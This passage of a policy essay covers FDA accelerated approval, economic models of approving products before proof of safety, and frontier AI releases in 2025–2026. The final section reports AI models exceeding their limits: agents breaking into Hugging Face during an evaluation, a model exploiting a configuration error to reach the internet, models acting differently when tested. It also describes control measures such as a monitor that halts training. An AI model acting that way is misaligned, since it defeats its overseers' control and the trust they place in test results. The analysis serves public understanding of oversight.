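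Critics objected that Medicare had broken with precedent by demanding clinical data that the FDA had not. This is a real problem, because a company can hardly plan its trials if two agencies require different data. Restricting coverage is also unfair in a way that a ban isn't, because rich patients can pay for the drug themselves. But Medicare's restrictions at least produced evidence. Independence Blue Cross, a private insurer, announced that it would not cover any drug for the first 18 months after accelerated approval. That policy saves the insurer money, but it defeats the purpose of early access and produces no evidence about the drug.

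Aduhelm sold poorly. In January 2024 Biogen stopped developing and selling it to concentrate on lecanemab, according to BioSpace's *5 Accelerated Approvals Gone Wrong*. FDA's *Withdrawn* list for neurological and other non-cancer drugs shows that the approval ended on 1 November 2024, almost 41 months after it began. Aduhelm counts as a withdrawal even though it did not fail its confirmatory trial, which never settled whether the drug worked.

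### What Congress changed

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) of December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards. Under the agency's guidance, the trial must have started enrolling patients, be making progress and have a realistic completion date.

The FDA approved the lymphoma drug pralatrexate in 2009 with no confirmatory trial running. Doctors then adopted the drug as part of ordinary care, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial. Fourteen years later the company still had not completed one, and the latest plan runs to 2030.

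The FDA used its new power in March 2024 to reject two applications from Regeneron for a blood cancer drug, because the confirmatory trials had only reached a preliminary safety phase, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. But the rule is hard on small companies. Stealth BioTherapeutics, whose drug treats a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, had planned to fund its trial by selling a voucher that it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let the company start enrolling patients early the next year.

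Some evidence suggests that starting confirmatory trials early speeds full approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), studied 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that became full approvals. The median wait was 2.78 years if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years if it was not. The early start may not explain the whole gap, because companies may begin trials sooner for drugs they believe in. Drugs that later proved to extend life also converted faster, in a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 for the rest.

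FDORA also requires companies to report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. These reports make it harder for a regulator to overlook a missing trial for years, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with missing pesticide studies. Reporting can't speed up the trials themselves.

Under the Act's faster withdrawal procedure, the company gets notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA has to convene outside advisers only if the company asks and no panel has already considered the issue. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* points out that the law set no time limits for these steps. The agency first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma whose confirmatory trial had failed. It proposed withdrawal on 7 July 2023 and ended the approval on 23 February 2024, less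 than eight months later, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena. The process still took more than 60 meetings, according to Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, in Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

Finally, Congress made it a prohibited act for a company to neglect its confirmatory study or fail to report on it in time. Previously the FDA could threaten to withdraw the drug, but doing so would also harm patients if the drug worked. Now it can also seek a court order or a prosecution. Companies have a strong financial reason to delay. The health department's inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. The new powers will deter delay only if companies expect the FDA to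 use them.

### The programme's record

Accelerated approval can look like a success or a failure, depending on which published figures are used. *Data-Driven Insights*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports accelerated approval, counted every approval since the pathway began. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) compared the trials' timing with their deadlines. A 2024 study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff in the medical journal JAMA, reported on by Fierce Pharma, examined whether cancer drugs had helped patients live longer or better.

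| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 approvals from June 1992 to December 2024 | 54% converted to full approval, 13% withdrawn, 32% ongoing |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 100 confirmatory trials completed or due by September 2021, for approvals since 2012 | 54 late |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up | 43% showed clinical benefit, 63% converted |
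| Tibau and colleagues | 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, followed to August 2024 | 61% converted, 18% withdrawn, 20% ongoing |

An "approval" here means one drug for one use, so a drug with three uses can count three times.

The 54% conversion rate is low partly because many of the approvals are recent. Of the 110 still ongoing, the FDA had granted 87 within the previous five years. The effect is clearer in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, by Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), which found that 44 of the 52 approvals from the first decade had converted, but only 51 of the 167 from the third. The newer approvals had less time to convert, so the drop doesn't show that the drugs were worse.

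Half of the 54 late trials in Deshmukh and colleagues' study had met their requirements by the cutoff, typically about a year after the deadline. Another 24 were unfinished and a median of 1.8 years overdue. Cancer trials were late much less often than trials for other diseases (39 of 84, compared with 15 of 16). If anything, the study understates the share of trials that were late, because it counted trials due after September 2021 only if they had finished early.

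In the JAMA study, the FDA converted 29 of 46 accelerated approvals (63%) to regular approval, but only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Another 19 had not shown one, and seven had no results yet, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine approvals without proof of such a benefit.

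It could do so because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate, such as the time until a tumour grows. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, found that for 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate. A decent argument for this is that patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real gain in survival. But such trials leave open whether patients will live longer or feel better, which is probably what patients care about most.

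The pathway has also done a lot of good by giving patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a modelled estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. The average gain was about three and a half months per patient, though the gains were surely very uneven.

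### What a low withdrawal rate means

A withdrawal rate of 13% could mean that the FDA chooses drugs well or that it rarely removes the ones that don't work. The rate would be 13% if 13% of approved drugs didn't work and the agency removed all of them, but also if 39% didn't work and it removed a third of those.

The timing of withdrawals suggests that weak enforcement explains a good part of the early record. By the dates in FDA's *Withdrawn* list for cancer drugs, the agency or the companies ended eight approvals before 2021 and 23 from 2021 to 2024. The number jumped because the FDA's cancer office went through its old approvals looking for "dangling" and "delinquent" ones that still lacked proof of benefit. A sudden fall in the quality of new drugs can't explain the jump, since many of the drugs withdrawn from 2021 to 2024 had been on sale for years. Companies voluntarily gave up 20 approvals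 in two years, most of them because of this push, according to Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals*. Most of this came before FDORA, which suggests that the FDA had more power than it had been using.

No cancer approval ended in 2025. The FDA may have cleared its backlog, or it may have been paying less attention after staff cuts, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

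Patients may also stop using a drug before its approval ends. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a study by Hwang and colleagues of four withdrawn cancer uses of drugs that stayed on the market for other cancers. Formal withdrawal took between one and 47 months, but doctors generally prescribed the drugs less for these uses after the confirmatory trials failed. Use did not always fall to zero. Some doctors probably kept prescribing romidepsin, for example, because its failed trial had hinted at a benefit in certain types of lymphoma. The study covered only commercially insured patients, and it couldn't separate the effect of doctors' judgement from that of insurers' refusal to pay.

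### The inspector general's review

The Aduhelm dispute also led the inspector general to check whether the FDA had handled other drugs in the same way. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, published in January 2025, examined 24 drugs and found problems with three. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) identifies them as Aduhelm, Makena and eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. For two of them, it relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan, which makes it easier to mistake a chance finding for a real effect.

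Three out of 24 is reassuring about routine cases, but the safeguards failed in disputed cases, which are the ones they exist for. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA refused, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The FDA accepted a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

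### Elevidys

Sarepta, the maker of eteplirsen, also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne that costs $3.2 million for a single treatment. It gives patients' cells a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin, the muscle protein they lack. In 2023 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for young children who could still walk, because treated children produced the shortened protein.

The confirmatory trial missed its main goal. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated children improved by 2.6 points and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time a child took to stand up, looked better, and parents argued that these gains mattered to their families. In June 2024 the FDA nevertheless gave Elevidys full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

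Several patients then died of acute liver failure. The protein measurement could not have warned of this, because it did not measure the treatment's other effects on the body. Doctors had treated nearly 1,000 patients by then, and they knew more about the dangers than about the benefits. Patients cannot stop a gene therapy once they have had it, so ending the approval protects only people who have not yet been treated.

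In 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, without going through the withdrawal procedure. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticise the FDA for giving families no chance to comment. That is a fair complaint about a permanent withdrawal, but the formal procedure is too slow when a treatment may be causing deaths. Even the expedited version took seven months for Pepaxto. A short pause while officials investigate, like the one for the Janssen vaccine in 2021, seems reasonable if they explain it and say what would end it. The approval for patients who could not walk ended on 12 January 2026, less than 19 months after it began.

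### A confirmatory trial that found a harm

Two cancer drugs, Xpovio and Tazverik, also lost accelerated approvals in 2026. Tazverik's case was more alarming. In April the FDA removed a lymphoma use from Xpovio's label, though the drug remains on sale for multiple myeloma, according to BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026).

Tazverik received accelerated approval in 2020 for a rare sarcoma and for follicular lymphoma. The FDA already knew that 1.7% of patients developed new blood cancers. In a later randomised trial, which combined Tazverik with two other drugs, 18 of the 318 patients who took it developed a new blood cancer, and three of them died. No one in the control group developed one. The trial's independent monitors advised every patient on Tazverik to stop immediately. Its maker, Ipsen, began pulling the drug from the market on 9 March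 2026, and the approval formally ended on 22 June, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug* (2026).

The control group made the danger clear, because cancer patients can develop second cancers for other reasons. Confirmatory drug trials are mainly meant to test benefit, but this one did more for safety than about six years of ordinary use. It also protected its participants better than other patients, who had no monitoring board watching their results.

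### Proposals in 2026

Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including drug makers, insurers, patient advocates and regulatory experts, and found that most liked the 2022 reforms. Their main new proposal is that the FDA should say publicly, before a confirmatory trial, how large an improvement it expects and by when. They also want the agency to publish a report on what went wrong with the surrogate if the trial fails. This would need a change in the law, since much of the information is confidential. Setting a target in advance seems the most useful of their ideas. The FDA never said how long Avastin had to delay tumour growth, and a target would have made it harder to convert Elevidys to full approval after a failed trial.

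They also want outside advisers to review every accelerated approval, and patients to give informed consent before taking such a drug. Doctors already ask for consent in trials, but patients who get the same drug through ordinary care often don't know that its benefit is unproven. ICER's paper proposes tying what insurers pay to the expected benefit, with refunds in some cases if patients don't improve. Drug makers reply that small companies need early revenue to pay for their trials.

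The paper suggests that the FDA should have to start withdrawal proceedings when a company misses its deadline without a good excuse. It recommends extra reviews for the groups of drugs with the weakest evidence, rather than having approvals expire by default, partly because several interviewees thought the FDA needs discretion when a trial is late or ambiguous. Discretion is useful when a rare disease makes recruitment slow, but it also let pralatrexate stay on sale for 14 years without an answer on whether it helps patients. A rule that forces the FDA to start proceedings, but leaves the outcome to its judgement, would at least make it explain such a delay.

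## Economic models of permitting before proof, 1974 to 2026

In the cases so far, early permission worked best when the evidence arrived promptly and the regulator acted on it. Economists have tried to work out how quickly the evidence must arrive, and when a regulator should wait for it before giving permission. Their answers depend mainly on whether harm stops when use stops, and whether anyone can learn about the harm without using the product.

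### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the basic argument in a 1974 paper about developing wild land. A builder who waits a year can still build, but nobody can restore the land after building on it. Waiting is therefore valuable if people will learn more in the meantime about what the land is worth untouched. A planner who only compares average benefits with average costs ignores the value of waiting and builds too readily, even if the planner has no special dislike of risk.

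Suppose, for illustration, that a product has a 20% chance of being harmful. Each year of use brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a harm of 3 if it is not, and after one year everyone finds out which. A year's use is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so release looks worthwhile. Over two years, an irreversible release is worth 0.4. Waiting a year, then releasing the product only if it is safe, is worth 0.8. But releasing it now and withdrawing it after a year if it proves harmful is worth 1.0.

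Provisional approval is meant to achieve that last result. It does better than waiting only if withdrawal actually happens and ends the harm.

### A worked example with a withdrawal lag

Studies usually take longer than a year, and withdrawal takes time too. The next example is also invented and comes from none of the papers discussed here. Let *p* be the chance that a product is harmful (in the earlier comparison of permission and refusal, *p* was the chance that it was good). Let *b* be the yearly benefit if it is safe, *h* the yearly harm if it is harmful, *T* the length of the study in years, and *L* the withdrawal lag. Compared with waiting for the study, provisional approval gives people *T* extra years of a safe product, or *T* + *L* years of a harmful one. On average it gains

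(1 − *p*) × *b* × *T* − *p* × *h* × (*T* + *L*)

Take *p* = 0.2, *b* = 1, *h* = 3 and *T* = 3.

| Withdrawal lag | Average gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 0 |
| 4 years | −1.8 |

A one-year lag eliminates the entire gain. The lag was two years for Avastin and more than three for Makena, though those drugs' benefits and harms surely differed from these.

If a harmful product also has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000, this subtracts about 0.2 × 3 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 6 over the three years of the study. The gain of 0.6 becomes a loss of about 5.4, even if withdrawal is immediate. With no lag, early permission now makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about 7%, compared with 25% without the risk of disaster.

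Faster withdrawal can't fix this, because the disaster may happen while the study is still running. Three years without a disaster also offer little reassurance, because a harmful product would go that long without one 97% of the time. If that were the only evidence, it would lower the estimated chance that the product is harmful from 20% to about 19.5%.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

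In the worked example, the regulator decides once now and again when the study ends. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) instead let the evidence arrive continuously, and ask how a regulator should combine approval, withdrawal and liability.

The model has two phases. In the first, a firm pays for research before selling its product. In the second, the product is on sale and its use produces evidence, perhaps at a different speed. Everyone sees the results and updates the estimated chance that the product is good. An ideal planner would set three thresholds for that chance: a low one at which to abandon research, a high one at which to release the product, and one in between at which to withdraw it. The planner demands more confidence to release a product than to keep it on sale, because research before release is safer, while withdrawal is final and ends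 the learning.

The firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would start selling at once and never stop. But society may gain more from a good product than the firm does, as when a vaccine protects people who never bought it.

The best mix of rules depends on the size of that extra benefit. Henry and colleagues show that if there is none, liability alone is enough, because a firm that pays for all the harm faces the same gains and losses as society. If the extra benefit is modest, the regulator should use the ideal planner's thresholds for approval and withdrawal and add some liability. Without liability, the firm would test poor prospects for too long, hoping for a lucky result. If the extra benefit is large, the regulator should drop liability and make both thresholds more lenient than the planner's, because the main danger is then that the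 firm will decide the research is not worth doing.

This fits some of what governments do. Most consumer products need no approval, but their makers can be sued. New drugs need long trials, and successful suits over them are rarer. American courts have not settled how far approval should protect a firm. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that approval shielded a medical device maker from certain state lawsuits, but in 2009 it refused the same protection to a drug maker.

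The case for leniency is weaker for provisional approval. In the model, evidence after release arrives at a pace the firm does not control, and the product is withdrawn as soon as the estimate falls to the threshold. But drug and pesticide makers controlled the pace of their studies, and withdrawals were slow. In the main model, harm is also a steady flow. Henry and colleagues note that in an extension where harm comes as a single event, liability no longer leads the firm to withdraw the product afterwards, because the damage is already done, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal.

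Reconsidering an approval isn't always worthwhile either. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities, such as company mergers, that are costly to undo and whose effects can be learned only once they are under way. They identify conditions in which the regulator should promise not to reconsider.

### Why a firm that is already selling may study slowly

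Provisional approval can turn a firm's financial incentive to finish a safety study quickly into an incentive to delay it. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year from a product that has a 20% chance of proving harmful. Before approval, finishing the study a year sooner brings an 80% chance of an extra year's sales, worth 8 on average. After provisional approval, the firm is already selling, so finishing sooner gains it nothing if the product is safe and loses it a year's sales if the product is harmful. The average loss is 2, not counting the cost of the study.

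Full approval may bring extra sales, which would restore some of the reward. But if the study takes six years under provisional approval instead of the three it would have taken under refusal, the worked example's gain of 0.6 becomes a loss of 1.2, even with no withdrawal lag.

A regulator could demand a bond, money that the firm deposits and gradually loses if the study is late. In this example, losing a little over 2 a year would be enough to cancel the penalty for finishing the study quickly. But the firm may know more than the regulator. If it privately thinks the chance of harm is 60%, the bond has to cost it more than 6 a year. If it is certain its product will fail, the bond has to cost more than the full yearly profit of 10, and a small company might not be able to raise the money.

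Liability can give a firm a financial reason to find out whether its product is harmful. If the firm must pay 15 for every year it sells a harmful product, it loses 5 a year after counting its profit, so it would rather know sooner. But someone has to prove the harm first, and the firm's own study may be the best source of proof. If the firm expects to avoid payment by not doing the study, it has a reason not to do it. It also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the firm is worth.

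Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on sale. It can fine the firm if someone proves the harm, and may be able to ban the product without that proof.

They find that if the rules lead the regulator to the best decisions after release, the firm has no reason to investigate harm beforehand. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator leaves a product on the market if nobody knows how harmful it is, so evidence of harm would only bring the firm a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows how large the harm is. The firm could avoid the ban by showing this, but the fine would then take all its profit.

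To make the firm investigate, the regulator must sometimes be able to ban products that would be better left on sale, or must limit fines so that a firm with tolerable results keeps some profit. This supports making permission depend on evidence from the firm. However, Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products, such as asbestos, that are hard to change once the harm is known. A firm that could repair its product would have more reason to look for faults.

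If approval expires by default, the regulator doesn't have to prove harm to end it. Once the end date passes, a firm without a finished study can't sell, so it loses sales by delaying further, just as it did before approval. A firm that expects bad results will still use the whole term, but it can't extend the term by delaying its study. This works only if the regulator enforces the end date, which Japan's health ministry did not do for HeartSheet.

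### Gradual adoption

A regulator can also control how widely people use a technology while they learn about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) focuses on this choice for technologies, such as generative AI, that could spread through the whole economy and speed up its growth but might also turn out to have very harmful uses.

In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology may prove harmful, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. As years pass without harm, people become more confident that there won't be any. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the sectors with the least to lose switch first. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later.

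Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

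A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth makes earlier adoption better.

These decades follow from assumed numbers and are not a forecast. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to only about 8%, which is why adoption takes so long. If researchers could find the danger sooner, the best adoption path would be much shorter.

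Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxing each sector by the expected damage its firms ignore would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about every sector. A uniform tax requires less information but can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, which is a problem if the most profitable uses are also the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while letting the others choose freely. In the terms used for drugs and pesticides, this is a scope limit.

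### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how important this assumption is, because a regulator learns nothing by waiting if people can learn about harm only by using the technology.

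The two-year product from the beginning of this section makes the difference clear. These are its average values under each assumption.

| | Wait a year | Release, with withdrawal possible | Release permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes with time | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Evidence comes only from use | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Waiting is better than permanent release only if evidence accumulates over time even when nobody uses the product. If evidence comes only from use, a regulator that can later withdraw the product may want to try it, even if the regulator expects it to do slightly more harm than good.

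A partial release can be better still when nobody can undo the release. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm during the first period equals the share of possible use that occurs. With the same numbers, the best choice is to release the product permanently to two-thirds of users, which is worth about 0.47. If a release to a tenth of users were certain to reveal the harm, it would be worth 0.76, almost as much as waiting for evidence that comes by itself.

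This gives a new reason for scope limits, because a small release is valuable if it yields nearly as much information as a large one. That is plausible for common harms but much less so for rare ones. If Americans had received a tenth as many doses of the Janssen vaccine, the clots that led to the pause might well not have appeared.

Some dangers, such as a failure of a reactor's emergency cooling, are easier to find through deliberate experiments than through ordinary use. But people learn about these dangers by waiting only if someone runs the experiments in the meantime. Gans adds that laboratory tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, because those changes are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

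### Speed limits

A regulator often doesn't know what a developer is learning, or how quickly. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for rules that work acceptably however the developer learns. In their model, the developer is more eager to continue than the regulator and learns privately as development proceeds. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by charging a fixed fee at the start and no further tax until development reaches a hard limit.

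Below the limit, the developer can still react to bad news. If even a developer that is keener than the regulator decides to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which a developer that sees no disaster becomes a little more confident and continues, although the regulator would stop given the same evidence. This could happen in the worked example, where three quiet years barely changed the estimated risk. Under many other rules, including a steady tax on development, the possible losses from weak optimism have no upper bound.

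The regulator can move the limit as it learns more. It should do so only because its own estimate has changed, so it needs enough expertise to make one.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by the same economists, combines learning by use with learning by waiting. Expanding a technology provides information about it but can't be reversed, while waiting at its present scale provides other information. In the paper's solution, the regulator caps how far the developer may expand the technology in each period. It sets the cap at the level it would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself.

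The cap guarantees that society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator ran the technology, whatever the developer privately knows. No other rule has a better worst case. The proof relies on the developer gaining relatively more from success, or losing relatively less from failure, than society does. If such a developer goes slower than the cap allows, its reason for caution also serves society. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has finitely many possible scales, the cap is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to replace it later.

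The cap does not guarantee that the technology is safe. The regulator averages only over the possibilities it recognises, and it will set the wrong cap if its estimate is mistaken. The cap also has to be enforceable, and the paper leaves open who should set it and how to monitor it. Still, the paper gives a useful standard for judging real decisions. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed wider use of clothianidin while its question about bees was unresolved. Under a speed limit, the agency would have had to justify each expansion by what it had learned so far.

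### What the models leave out

All these models require someone to describe the possible harm in advance. Most have a good state and a bad state, with a known chance of each. Even the two papers by Koh and Sanguanmoo, which allow for almost any way of learning, assume the regulator knows how much society would gain or lose in each state. Nobody could have sensibly estimated the chance that a loose zirconium liner would block the coolant in Fermi 1. A regulator can add a margin for surprises, but the models offer no way to calculate how large it should be.

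Most of the models also have a single developer, or firms that all face the same rules. A cap on one company may just shift the market to a rival outside the regulator's reach. Society would then still bear much of the risk, but lose the evidence the first company would have produced. Figueroa and colleagues include competition, but not between firms under different governments. Each firm in their model investigates harm less than a monopolist would, because it could lose the lead by doing so. Total investigation can still be higher because several firms are investigating, and this is more likely when luck largely decides who wins.

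Finally, the regulators in these models care about the public or consumers, not their own survival. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that industry can capture a specialised agency, but leave the problem to later work. The Atomic Energy Commission hurried because it wanted private reactors to succeed, but an agency that expects blame for a disaster and little credit for a good product has reason to wait too long. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom others will judge once the results are known. When the risks are unclear, that regulator limits or delays approval even if no new information is expected. Adding political pressure to the models would therefore not always favour earlier approval.

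## Frontier AI models released with safety questions open, 2025 and 2026

In those economic models, regulators decide when a technology may spread. In 2025 and 2026, frontier AI developers mostly made that decision themselves, under policies they had written. They released their most capable models with extra safeguards, saying they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability.

### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

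When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not established whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said it could not clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. It therefore applied the safeguards that its policy sets for models with this ability, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These safeguards protect the model against theft and block a narrow range of questions about such weapons.

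OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated the system as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

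OpenAI later made the same assumption routine for cybersecurity. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company says it plans as though each new model could reach the "High" level. A model at that level could break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give real help with stealthy attacks on companies and industrial sites.

When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, it is sensible to assume that it is, because wrongly assuming it is safe could kill people, while the opposite mistake costs money and annoys some users. The safety argument then depends entirely on the safeguards, and rating the model as dangerous is no evidence that they work. Developers kept releasing models even though they could no longer argue that the models were incapable of serious harm and had no established argument to replace that one.

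### Astra, from doubt to a "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework, in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of test results. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it had stronger safeguards, according to SecurityBuzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability*.

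After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

A drug regulator would find this sequence strange. The answer took 25 days, far less than any confirmatory drug trial, but it led to restrictions on the model rather than refusal. That isn't necessarily reckless, because the same ability helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the restrictions. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, even work unrelated to security.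 A company that accepts such interruptions probably takes the danger seriously, but a filter that stops a lot of legitimate work may still miss a skilled attacker.

### What the tests could not settle

One common measure of an AI agent is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons, said in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model that scored above 16 hours could have a true time horizon of 20 hours or 200. To argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm, a developer needs a test that the model fails, and METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

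Tests are also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, gave this warning about its own results for a DeepSeek model, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Repeating the tests does not help much, because a model that recognises them all as tests may behave well in every one and still behave differently in ordinary use.

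Developers also look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that models write out before they act. This works only while people can follow the reasoning and it reflects what drives the model's actions. If changes in training make either less true, finding no signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Pauses in training

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose the market to a less careful rival. But the pause now depends on how close the rivals are as well as on how dangerous the model is, so the commitment is weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to hurry.

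OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first followed an attack in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave that attack and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. For two weeks OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

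In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

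The report also describes a new system called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model answers. A second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research stops until it is working again. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. These conditions are much more specific than a promise to be careful, but OpenAI set them and decided when it had met them.

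An AI model, unlike a half-built reactor, can do damage while its developer is still training and testing it. A review before public release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Late in September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. On 17 November, about seven weeks after the report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use. The next day it said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

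Exame also reports on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk.

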